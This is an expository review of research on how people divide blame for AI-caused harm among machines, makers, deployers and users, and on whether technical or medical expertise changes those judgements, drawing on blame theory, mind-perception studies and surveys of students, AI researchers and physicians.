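# How technical expertise shapes whether people blame AI systems or their makers

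## What blame, expertise and anthropomorphism mean in these studies

When an AI system harms someone, people can blame the system, the company or engineers who made it, the organisation that deployed it, or the person using it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments and surveys on how people choose among these parties, and a few have asked whether people who understand the technology choose differently. There is only limited and mixed direct evidence for the common assumption that understanding how a machine works shifts people's blame from the machine to its maker. Researchers have also studied anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, which may explain why anyone blames a machine at all.

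A 2023 lawsuit shows how many parties people could blame for an AI system's alleged harm. Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that physicians had approved further care for these patients and that the families alleged the insurer used the algorithm to deny it. The families also alleged that the insurer knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict served only as a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Someone who believes the families could blame the engineers who built the algorithm (its makers), the insurer that put it into service (its deployer), the case managers who worked with it, or the algorithm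 itself.

### Cause, blame and liability

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. People can also be blamed for harm they did not directly inflict. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) gives the example of a man who lets his pit bull roam around a park, where it bites a child. People blame the owner because he could have put the dog on a leash. Makers of AI systems are in a position similar to the owner's.

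When computers are involved, harm tends to have more causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

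Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, which is separate from blame. Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay without finding it at fault. Killoran and Park sort the existing rules roughly by party: product liability applies to designers and developers, negligence to the institutions that deploy a system, and contributory negligence to its users. None of these rules makes the AI system itself liable, so even if someone puts all the blame on the algorithm, a person or company will still have to pay.

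Many studies measure "responsibility" instead of blame. Malle and colleagues call "responsibility" "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers have used it for causation, foreknowledge, duty and blame itself. They also note that factors such as intention and foresight affect ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame. Two studies may therefore seem to disagree about AI only because participants rated responsibility in one and blame in the other.

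### How people arrive at blame

Some research on AI takes its account of blame from the Path Model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014). In this model, blame is a judgement about an agent, as distinct from a judgement that an action was wrong, and it needs grounds. People will accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why" about an action, but they expect a reason why someone deserves blame.

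The path begins when a person notices that something has broken a norm, such as when a patient who needed care did not get it. The person then considers whether an agent caused this. If no agent did, the person may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. Self-propelled movement is enough to make something look like an agent, even to infants, but not enough for blame. A morally eligible agent must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them.

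People next judge whether the agent acted intentionally. The everyday concept of acting intentionally has five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. If people think the agent acted intentionally, they consider its reasons, and good reasons can reduce blame almost to nothing. If they think the harm was unintentional, they consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and, if so, whether the agent had the mental capacity to foresee the harm and the physical capacity to avert it. People blame the agent for unintentional harm only if they see, or take for granted, both obligation and capacity.

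In the nH Predict case, someone who believes the families' account would probably see the insurer's conduct as intentional and then consider its reasons. If the engineers meant no harm, how much they are to blame depends on whether they should have caught the errors and whether they could have.

Malle and colleagues concede that most earlier research had tested the model's components in isolation. Obligation had received especially little direct testing, since most experiments describe people who obviously have the duty in question. Their own laboratory then ran the first comprehensive tests, and other researchers have since tested the model with mock jurors in an AI case. The order of the steps is more open to doubt. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a published reply to the theory, argues that judgements of blame and of causation may each revise the other. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals,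 Control, and Causation* fit this view. Participants rated actors who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant actors who did the same thing, apparently because it was easier to imagine how the knowledgeable ones could have prevented the outcome. If this carries over to AI, people will see a maker who seems to have known about a risk as more of a cause of the harm, as well as more blameworthy.

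### Where technical knowledge could enter

Technical knowledge could change what a person believes about the machine. Someone who thinks of nH Predict as a statistical tool with no grasp of norms has no reason to treat it as an eligible agent and will consider the people involved instead. Someone who doesn't think of it that way may imagine that the algorithm weighed a patient's case and rejected it. Killoran and Park include ignorance among their three types of blame directed at AI, meaning that people blame the system because they do not understand how it produces its outputs. Their opinion article builds on earlier empirical work but reports no new test of whether knowledge eliminates such blame.

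Knowledge could also change beliefs about what the maker was able to foresee or prevent, but it is much less clear whether this would increase or reduce blame. An engineer who knows that a routine test would have exposed the fault might blame the maker more than a layperson would, while one who knows that no test would have found it might blame the maker less.

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives the best-known argument for blaming makers less. Matthias reasons that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they could control and knew enough about. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for it while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for flaws. But a learning machine keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day makes an executive wait half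 an hour and miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone else could have predicted or prevented this, so on his account nobody had enough control to be responsible. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. I think this point deserves more than a footnote, because a maker who cannot foresee a particular error can often foresee errors of that kind.

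Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there is no gap, and that if anything too many people are responsible. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Williams's lorry driver, who ran over a child through no fault of his own, owes the parents an explanation. Likewise, the engineers, testers, designers and users of a self-driving vehicle all owe one after a crash. But this reply works only by changing the kind of responsibility at issue, from blame to a duty to answer for harm. A maker could owe an explanation, give a good one, and deserve no blame.

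There is some evidence that the Path Model's questions matter when a machine is involved. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) used a mushroom-picking game and found that how much participants blamed each party for an AI system's wrong classification depended on the obligation and capacity they thought that party had to prevent it.

### Seeing a mind in a machine

If blame needs an agent that can follow norms, it matters how much mind people see in a machine. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters in pairs, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey dealt with one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. The 2,399 completed surveys revealed two groups of capacities, and ratings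 within each group rose and fell together. Experience, the apparent capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Agency, the apparent capacity to plan and act, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. These results are the usual basis for expecting people to blame machines that seem able to plan and decide. They offer limited support for it, because only one of the thirteen characters was a machine, and "morality" was one of the capacities that made up agency, so some link with punishment was likely from the start.

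The number of dimensions is also in dispute. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) used a longer list of capacities and found three. Experience stayed largely the same, but agency split into two dimensions, moral and mental regulation (holding values, deliberating, choosing) and reality interaction (perceiving, remembering, communicating). A chatbot that converses fluently might seem strong on reality interaction and weak on moral regulation, and a single agency score would hide the difference.

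In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. The AI system with the highest perceived agency was Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, at about 39, compared with 94 for an adult human. Participants also rated moral agency by answering how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the AI systems on moral agency, at about 55, roughly level with a chimpanzee and well ahead of Cicero, perhaps partly because participants considered how much damage a car can do. Perceived agency predicted moral agency among the AI systems, but perceived experience predicted it about as strongly, which the two-dimensional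 theory does not predict.

### What counts as expertise

Ladak and colleagues also asked participants how often they used AI or robotic devices and how often they read or watched material about them. This familiarity had no significant association with moral agency once the analysis controlled for perceived agency and experience. But a person can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, so the result is very weak evidence against an effect of expertise.

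Other studies use measures that come closer to expertise. Formal training, such as a computer science degree, teaches people how programs work, though an older degree may have covered little about systems that learn from data. AI researchers know the methods and how they typically fail. People who build systems for a living also know how much testing a product gets and who approves its release, and when they judge a maker, they are judging their own profession. A physician asked about a diagnostic tool has expertise in the field where the tool is used. She can tell whether a competent doctor would have caught the mistake, but may know nothing about how engineers trained the model.

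Experimenters can also supply the knowledge themselves. In the first study of *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, techniques that made the AI system more transparent reduced the blame it received. This approach lets researchers decide at random who gets the information, whereas people with degrees or careers in computing differ from everyone else in many other ways that might affect whom they blame. However, a short explanation is a poor substitute for years of practice.

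### Dividing blame or rating it

Researchers measure blame in two main ways. With a fixed-total scale, respondents divide 100% of the blame among the parties. With separate scales, they rate each party independently, so they can blame one more without blaming another less.

A fixed total produces negative correlations whatever people think. Suppose respondents divide 100% among K parties. The total is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero. The variance of a total equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different parties. If each party's share has the same variance σ², and the average covariance between two parties is c, then

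0 = Kσ² + K(K − 1)c, which gives c = −σ²/(K − 1).

Dividing by σ² turns the covariance into a correlation, so the average correlation is −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two parties, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four. The average can differ when the variances are unequal. But each party's covariances with the others still add up to minus its own variance, so any party whose share varies must correlate negatively with at least one other.

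In a study with four parties, a correlation of −0.33 between blame for the machine and blame for the maker is therefore not evidence that people see the two as rivals. The same caution applies to the correlations in Joo's data on humanlike machines. Averages have a similar problem. If people give 25% each to a machine, its maker, its deployer and its user, and a more humanlike design raises the machine's share to 40%, the other three must lose 15 points between them. A five-point loss for the maker would look like blame displacement, in which the maker gets less blame because the machine gets more, even if nobody's opinion of the maker has changed.

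In two experiments reported in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), university students read scenarios about automation failures and rated the responsibility of the operators, the developers and the AI system. The three ratings did not have to total 100%, and they added up to more. Schoenherr and Thomson take this as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational. That seems too harsh, because two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. Kiener quotes the philosopher Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". A student who gives 70% to the developer and 60% to the operator may be judging each one separately rather than dividing a fixed total.

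Schoenherr and Thomson also suggest that trust in the AI system might stand in for trust in its human developer. If blame works the same way, some people who blame "the AI" may have its maker in mind, and researchers could not detect this with either type of scale. On separate scales, some respondents also rate everybody highly, which raises the correlations between ratings. Still, a higher rating for the machine does not automatically lower the maker's on separate scales, so if the maker's rating falls when the machine becomes more humanlike, the scoring method did not cause the fall.

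## Computer science students in 1995 and informed participants in 2025

Understanding computers does not always stop people from blaming them. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 undergraduate computer science majors at a leading research university in California to find out whether people who blame a computer mean it or are just borrowing moral language. In interviews lasting an hour and a half each, about a fifth of the students consistently blamed the computer for its errors.

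### Who the students blamed

Friedman and Millett gave the students two scenarios. In one, a computer system that administers radiation treatment makes an error and gives a cancer patient an overdose, much as the Therac-25 had done a few years earlier. In the other, a system that rates job seekers makes an error and rejects a qualified worker.

Each scenario had three versions. In the first, the system ran with no human intervention. In the second, a person with little authority or relevant expertise operated it (a hospital orderly, in the radiation case). In the third, a person with plenty of both oversaw it (the attending physician). The students could blame the computer, its designer, its operator or the organisation's administrators, and gave reasons for blaming or not blaming them.

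On average, 21% of the students (about six) blamed the computer. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 38%.

The share did not differ significantly between the two scenarios or the three levels of human involvement. With only 29 students, though, the study could have missed a real effect of human oversight. Suppose six students blamed the computer when it ran alone and the other 23 never did. An exact test would find a significant effect of adding a physician only if all six stopped blaming the computer. If five did, the p-value would be 0.06.

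### Agreeing on how computers work

Friedman and Millett also asked whether computers can make decisions and whether they can have intentions. Of the students, 79% said that computers make decisions and 45% that computers have intentions. At least one of these capacities was attributed to computers by 83% of students, and both by 41%. These percentages imply that twelve students attributed only one capacity to computers, and eleven of them chose decision-making.

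About 24 students saw some agency in computers, but only about six blamed them. This fits the Path Model, in which an agent must also understand norms to be eligible for blame. Everyone who said that computers make decisions also said that they do it differently from humans, and 77% of those who saw intentions in computers said that these differ from human intentions.

Nearly all the students (95%) defended their answer about decision-making by pointing out that computers are deterministic, meaning that they follow rules or algorithms or have no free will. But they drew opposite conclusions. One student said that following a strict algorithm is "a decision but not an open-ended one". Another said that somebody else had already made the computer's decisions and programmed them into it.

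These two students both know how a program runs, and they do not seem to disagree about anything technical. They disagree about whether running a program counts as deciding, and learning more computer science would probably not settle this. Their disagreement is a serious problem for the idea that expertise removes blame from machines, because that idea depends on people who understand the mechanism agreeing on what kind of thing the machine is.

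The students had more trouble explaining their views on intentions. Among those who denied that computers have them, 36% again appealed to determinism, while others said computers lack emotions (14%), consciousness (7%) or a soul (7%). Most of the rest gave no real reason. The students who thought computers do have intentions gave no real reason either, although the interviewers pressed them just as hard.

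### Different reasons for computers and people

The students gave quite different reasons for blaming a computer than for blaming a person. The table shows the main kinds of reason as shares of all their justifications, averaged over the scenarios and versions.

| | The computer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for blaming | It took part in the events that led to the harm (96%) | They fell short of a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence (80%) |
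| Reasons for not blaming | It lacks the agency that blame requires (97%) | They met the expected standard (55%) or deferred to an authority (41%) |

The students who blamed the computer almost always gave a causal reason. In the Path Model, causing harm is only an early step towards blame, and hardly anyone went on to argue that the computer should have known better. Some of the six may have meant little more than that the error happened inside the machine. If so, 21% overstates how many students blamed the computer in the way they blamed negligent people.

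The exact percentages in the table are somewhat uncertain. A second scorer recoded 28% of the data and agreed with the original coding on 96% of the students' evaluations but only 74% of their justifications. The contrast between computers and people is probably too large for these scoring disagreements to explain.

### What the interviews leave open

Friedman and Millett interviewed nobody without technical training, so their results cannot show whether training makes people more or less likely to blame the computer. The 21% of computer science students who blamed it would suggest that training reduces such blame if the figure for history students were 40%, but that training increases it if the figure were 10%. Later surveys of both AI researchers and the public have covered responsibility, but they cannot replace the comparison group missing from these interviews.

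All 29 students were men from a single university. Friedman and Millett had tried hard to interview as many women as men, but too few women were enrolled in computer science.

The published results include no figure for how many students blamed the designer, which is a more important gap for the question of makers. The common claim is that experts blame the machine less and its maker more. The interviews show that some technically trained people do blame the machine, but they provide no evidence about whether those students blamed the designer any less than their classmates did.

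The students' expertise was in the computers of 1995. The claim that a programmer has already made all the computer's decisions is reasonable for a program with hand-written rules, but much less accurate for a system that learns from data, the kind that worried Matthias. A computer science student today might know this and be less sure about blaming the maker.

### Knowledge and responsibility in 2025

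Thirty years later, Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making*, directly tested how knowledge affects whom people hold responsible when an AI system or robot assists someone and the assistance fails. They ran an experiment and analysed data from 588 participants. Prior knowledge about AI and robots increased the responsibility that participants assigned both to the AI or robot and to its developer or provider.

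Responsibility ratings rose with knowledge for both the machine and its maker. This only partly supports the common claim that knowledge shifts responsibility from machine to maker, since the machine's rating should have fallen.

This could have happened for several reasons. People who know more about AI may expect more of it and judge it more harshly when it fails. They may also know more about how developers could have prevented the failure. Or they may care more about the subject and give stronger answers about everyone. Tsumura and Yamada found that participants assigned more responsibility to the developer or provider when the topic was very important to them, which gives the last explanation some support.

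The interpretation again depends on the type of scale. If participants divided a fixed total of responsibility, the extra share for the machine and the developer must have come from somebody else, most likely the person who accepted the help, so knowledge would have moved responsibility away from users. If they rated each party separately, the informed participants may just have been more willing to hold anyone responsible.

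Tsumura and Yamada published the study as a one-page abstract in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, and they do not specify the scale or explain how they determined who was informed. A quiz about machine learning would measure technical expertise much better than asking people how much they think they know. The term "prior knowledge" suggests that participants already had it, but the experimenters may instead have given it to some of them as part of the study. If they measured existing knowledge, other differences between informed and uninformed participants could have produced the result.

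The abstract also contains no scenarios, means or effect sizes, so readers cannot judge whether the effect of knowledge was large enough to matter. If the 588 participants were split evenly between high and low knowledge, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations would be statistically significant, and most people would call that a small effect. The term "developer or provider" is also a problem because it combines the maker with an organisation that may only have put the system into service.

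So the study is good evidence against taking the transfer for granted, and poor evidence about how much knowledge matters or why.

### People who point to the programming

Some people seem to shift blame from AI systems to their makers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants recruited in the United States. Participants read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or classified an emergency patient as non-critical and sent them to wait. They rated how much blame the AI system, its developer, and the firm or hospital using it each deserved on separate scales from 0 to 6, then explained their ratings.

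Lima and colleagues sorted participants' explanations of their ratings for the AI system into four overlapping categories and estimated how each was related to blame. They left out participants whose explanations were incomprehensible or who blamed no one in particular, which left 993. The table shows the estimated difference in blame, in points, when an explanation fell into a given category.

| What the explanation emphasised | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the firm or hospital |
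|---|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision or is to blame | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| Machines cannot be blamed | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| Developers programmed the system | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| The system's use or oversight by humans | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

Participants who emphasised programming blamed the AI system about one point less and its developer about half a point more, as the common claim predicts. But Lima and colleagues did not measure technical knowledge, so these participants may not have been better informed than the others. Anybody can write that a system "was just acting based on how it was programmed", and an expert on machine learning might be reluctant to put it that way. Participants also wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so some may have mentioned programming to justify a low rating they had already chosen.

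The increase in blame for developers was also less robust than the decrease for machines. In a simpler analysis, Lima and colleagues searched participants' explanations for words referring to the developer or the organisation using the system. Participants who used such words blamed the machine less in all three studies, by 0.85 to 1.17 points. They also blamed the developer slightly more, by 0.26 to 0.42 points, but this difference was statistically significant only in the second study.

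The second row of the larger table shows that participants who rejected the idea of blaming a machine did not blame the developer more. If anything, they blamed the developer slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant. Refusing to blame the machine is therefore not enough to shift blame to its maker, because people also have to think the maker controlled what the machine did.

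Almost all the reasons the 1995 students gave for not blaming the computer concerned its lack of agency. Such reasons could include both "software is not the kind of thing you can blame" and "someone programmed it to do that". Among the 2023 participants, these two thoughts were associated with different judgements of the developer.

In the first row, participants who thought of the machine as the decision-maker blamed both the machine and the developer more, just as Tsumura and Yamada's informed participants assigned more responsibility to both. Lima and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Some people may treat an AI system and its developer as more or less the same party. Others may hold the developer responsible for the machine as they would hold a boss responsible for an employee. Either reason would explain how blame for a machine and its maker can rise together, even among people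 without technical knowledge.

### Studies in which knowledge made no clear difference

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Across the studies, people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and they were less likely to hold the organisation responsible. In one sample of more than 150 tech workers in Norway, those who reported knowing more about AI were still less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination, and their knowledge did not appear to make a difference.

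This should count only slightly against the idea that experts blame the people behind a machine rather than the machine itself. Someone can blame a company without feeling outraged at it. The tech workers also rated their own knowledge, which probably varied much less than it would in a random sample of the public. Self-rating and limited variation both make a real effect harder to detect, and a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample of this size.

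There is also a reason to expect no effect here. The researchers attribute the weaker outrage to people's belief that algorithms are not motivated by prejudice, and an expert would share that belief. Learning more about AI gives nobody a reason to suspect the algorithm of sexism, although it might give them a reason to ask who chose the training data. In another of the studies, participants were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm, which is information about the makers rather than about how algorithms work.

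The null result for familiarity in the survey by Ladak and colleagues is weaker evidence still, because familiarity is an even looser measure than self-rated knowledge. Other researchers have mentioned experience as a possible influence without testing it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, an experiment in Japan, mentions previous experience of using robots only in its limitations, as something that might affect whom people hold responsible. Lima and colleagues suggest that people who understand AI technically may blame someone other than the machine, and leave this for future research.

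### Knowing how to use a system

Interviews suggest that people who are good at using AI may blame someone other than the machine or its maker, the only two parties that most discussions of expertise and blame consider. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 non-experts seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, it won a suspicious series of coin tosses against a user, and in another, it recommended a hotel inside a volcano to someone planning a holiday.

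Some interviewees blamed the programmer or developer because they thought whatever the chatbot did must have come from them. One said of a dishonest answer that "it's a problem with the programmer". Banks found this even among people who did not use such systems or had low AI literacy. People evidently do not need much technical knowledge to blame the maker, which is another reason to be careful with the explanations Lima and colleagues collected.

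Savvier users often blamed the person in the conversation for writing a poor prompt. This fits the Path Model, because someone who has learned to get better answers from a chatbot can see what the user might have done differently, while a novice may see only a bad answer. By the same logic, someone who has trained one might notice what its developer could have done differently.

Banks was the only analyst, and she did not count how many savvy and inexperienced interviewees blamed each party, so this difference is a hypothesis for a larger study to test. That study would need to ask about blame for the user as well as the machine and the maker, and to measure skill in using AI separately from knowledge of how it works. Otherwise, if experienced users blame other users and engineers blame other engineers, the two effects could cancel out and make expertise appear to have no effect.

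## AI researchers and physicians compared with the public

In some later surveys, unlike in the 1995 student interviews, experts and the public answered the same questions. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The AI researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, which is much better evidence of technical expertise than self-rated knowledge.

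### A conditional question about accountability

Most of the survey concerned subjective experience, which Dreksler and colleagues defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. In one question, respondents had to assume they were confident that an AI system had this ability and say whether it should then "be held accountable for its actions". Of the 231 researchers who answered, 74.0% agreed, as did 77.1% of the 340 members of the public.

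On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer was 1.05 among researchers and 1.22 among the public. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10, or 1.00 after correction for the number of tests in the survey). The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.37 to 0.03 for the difference (researchers minus public), so researchers may be somewhat less willing than the public to hold such a system accountable but are unlikely to be much more willing. Among the public, 57.7% strongly agreed, compared with 45.5% of researchers.

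These answers are about a hypothetical AI system with subjective experience, and someone could agree that it should be held accountable without blaming any existing system. Dreksler and colleagues also did not ask whether an AI system without subjective experience should be held accountable, so it is unclear how much that condition mattered to people. Accountability is also vaguer than blame. Some respondents may have had punishment in mind, while others may have meant only that someone should correct the system or switch it off.

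### Why researchers might still not blame a present system

Most respondents doubted that any existing system met the condition. Only 17% of researchers and 18% of the public thought that some AI system was already more likely than not to have subjective experience. The median researcher put the probability that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024 at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The difference in means (12% and 16%) was not significant after correction. The probability that a particular system that caused harm had subjective experience could be no higher than the probability that any system did. Most researchers could therefore accept machine accountability in principle but almost never think it applied to an actual system.

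But the same is true of most of the public, so these estimates do not explain why experts would blame machines less than other people do. Experts and the public differ much more in their beliefs about what it takes to do a job. The table shows some of these beliefs and two capacities that respondents could attribute to 2024 systems.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI needs subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist | 43% | 68% |
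| ... to match a skilled human judge | 33% | 61% |
| ... to match a skilled human teacher | 23% | 38% |
| ... to pass as human in an online chat | 21% | 31% |
| Some AI system probably already had desires or other motives and could act on them | 26% | 14% |
| Some AI system probably already had free will | 10% | 10% |

A program working as a therapist might give good advice for months and then some terrible advice. A person who thinks that good therapists must have feelings could take the good advice as a sign that the program has them, and conclude that it is responsible for the bad advice. A researcher who thinks that a program can do the job without feeling anything has no reason to draw that conclusion. This is only a possible explanation, since Dreksler and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge a harmful error. A layperson could also decide that the program has no feelings and so was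 never really doing therapy.

The last two rows show that researchers were more likely than the public to attribute motives to existing systems, and equally likely to attribute free will, which the survey defined as forming intentions and freely making decisions. These results suggest that experts don't simply see less mind in machines. But under the Path Model, neither motives nor subjective experience would be enough to make a system eligible for blame. A system could feel pain without understanding any rules, so the respondents who would hold it accountable were probably imagining a system that could do much more than feel.

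The researchers and the public also differed in ways other than expertise. About 85% of the researchers were men, 68% were 35 or younger, and fewer than half lived in North America. More than half used generative AI at least once a day, compared with 19% of the public. Among the public, more frequent users agreed less that an AI system with subjective experience should be held accountable. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for its many tests, but if the result is real, some of the small gap between researchers and the public could reflect how often people use AI rather than what they know about it.

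### Physicians and the public on medical errors

A survey published in 2021 compared the views of US physicians and the public on who should be held liable for errors in care delivered with medical AI.

| Party held liable | Physicians | US public |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 57.3% | 66.0% |
| The vendor of the AI system | 43.8% | 32.9% |
| The healthcare organisation | 29.2% | 22.6% |

Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor liable and less likely to hold the physician liable. This looks like the common claim that experts blame the maker more and the machine less, except that here the physician takes the machine's place. Still, more physicians held physicians liable than held the vendor liable.

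The percentages in each column add up to more than 100, so respondents could hold several parties liable. Physicians' figures for the vendor and the organisation were a combined 17.5 points higher than the public's, while their figure for the physician was only 8.7 points lower. Physicians therefore shifted some liability away from themselves and also held more parties liable. Because the question was about liability, some people may have chosen the vendor because it could afford to pay rather than because they thought it was at fault.

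*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarises the survey evidence as showing that the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians "more often assign liability to developers and institutions". That is right if it means more often than the public does, but it would be wrong to conclude that most physicians hold developers primarily liable.

### Newer surveys of clinicians and patients

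A later systematic review, *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), found little data on legal responsibility for errors involving medical AI, and no clear consensus in the data that existed.

Some of the disagreement between physicians and patients probably comes from how the questions were worded. In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 90.7% of 204 oncologists held AI developers responsible for "medico-legal problems associated with AI", while 47.1% named physicians and 43.1% hospitals. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (2024), more than 80% of participants held the mental health professional responsible for an error such as a wrong diagnosis. But when the same participants were asked who was responsible for making sure the AI program was safe, the most common answer was the company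 that created it (45.8%), followed by the professional (27%). Both groups may think of the product when asked about "problems associated with AI" and of the clinician when asked about a wrong diagnosis.

Studies that include both kinds of respondent show less of a gap. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for decisions, and physicians agreed that responsibility was ultimately theirs. The physicians added that they do not control how the systems are designed, and one would have preferred developers to share the responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of university students, found no significant difference between health students and others on whether the doctor or the programmer is responsible for errors. Neither result rules out the 2021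 gap, because the first study's evidence on this point is qualitative and the students in the second had not yet practised medicine.

Medical AI has also become more autonomous since 2021. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs without a physician reviewing each decision. The clinicians read four scenarios in which a patient was harmed and rated each of five parties' responsibility separately, from 0 to 5. They assigned more responsibility to organisations, such as AI companies and health systems, than to individuals. But they accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had referred the case to a clinician who then agreed with the AI.

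The Path Model predicts this result, since a clinician who never sees a case cannot prevent the error. The contrast between organisations and individuals is less informative, because the individuals included the patient, whom few people would hold responsible for an AI's prescription. LaRocco and colleagues did not survey the public, so their study cannot show whether laypeople would have judged the clinicians more harshly.

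### Three explanations for the gap

If physicians do hold vendors liable more often than the public does, technical knowledge might be the reason, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 27.9% of the oncologists were confident that they could tell how representative an AI model's data were, although 76.5% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI. Their lack of technical knowledge might even make them more likely to hold vendors liable, because a doctor who cannot check a model has a good reason to want its developer to answer for it.

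Physicians also know from their work how long a consultation lasts, whether anyone has time to check an algorithm's output, and who chose to buy the system. A patient may imagine a doctor having time to weigh the AI's advice, while a doctor may remember a crowded clinic. In the Path Model, this knowledge changes beliefs about the physician's capacity to prevent the error. Physicians can have this knowledge without understanding how the AI works.

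The third explanation is self-interest. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) argue in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that physicians' exposure to malpractice claims affects how willing they are to rely on AI. A physician who answers a survey about liability is partly answering a question about who should pay for her own mistakes. One physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

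Self-interest fits the direction of all three differences in the 2021 survey, but it can't fully explain them. Most physicians in that survey held physicians liable. Another physician in the same interviews said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026) said of wrong interpretations that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". These responses are evidence against a simple wish to escape blame, but weaker evidence against self-interest in general, because a profession that accepts final responsibility can also insist on making the final decision.

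In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 85% of the public but only 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now against the risks of AI systems with subjective experience. This was the closest the survey came to a question about makers' obligations. Researchers may have agreed less often because they knew more about which safeguards are premature, or because they were reluctant to impose duties on their own field.

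### A comparison that could separate them

Comparing physicians with the public cannot separate the three explanations, because physicians differ from the public in workplace knowledge, legal exposure and perhaps technical knowledge. A better study would give everyone the same cases, ask about blame and liability separately, and include groups that differ in only one of these respects. The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, predicts a difference in how people divide responsibility between the professional who used the system and its maker.

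| Comparison | Technical knowledge | Workplace knowledge | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with and without training in machine learning, judging the same medical error | Difference | No difference | No difference |
| Physicians and nurses from the same ward, when only a physician could be sued | No difference | No difference | Difference |
| Physicians judging a medical error and a similar error by a bank's lending system | No difference | Difference | Difference |

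Real groups would not match this neatly. Physicians who choose to study machine learning may be unusually enthusiastic about it, but researchers could avoid this problem by assigning the training at random. Nurses may have their own grievances about physicians. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing physicians who might have to pay damages personally with those whose employers would pay.

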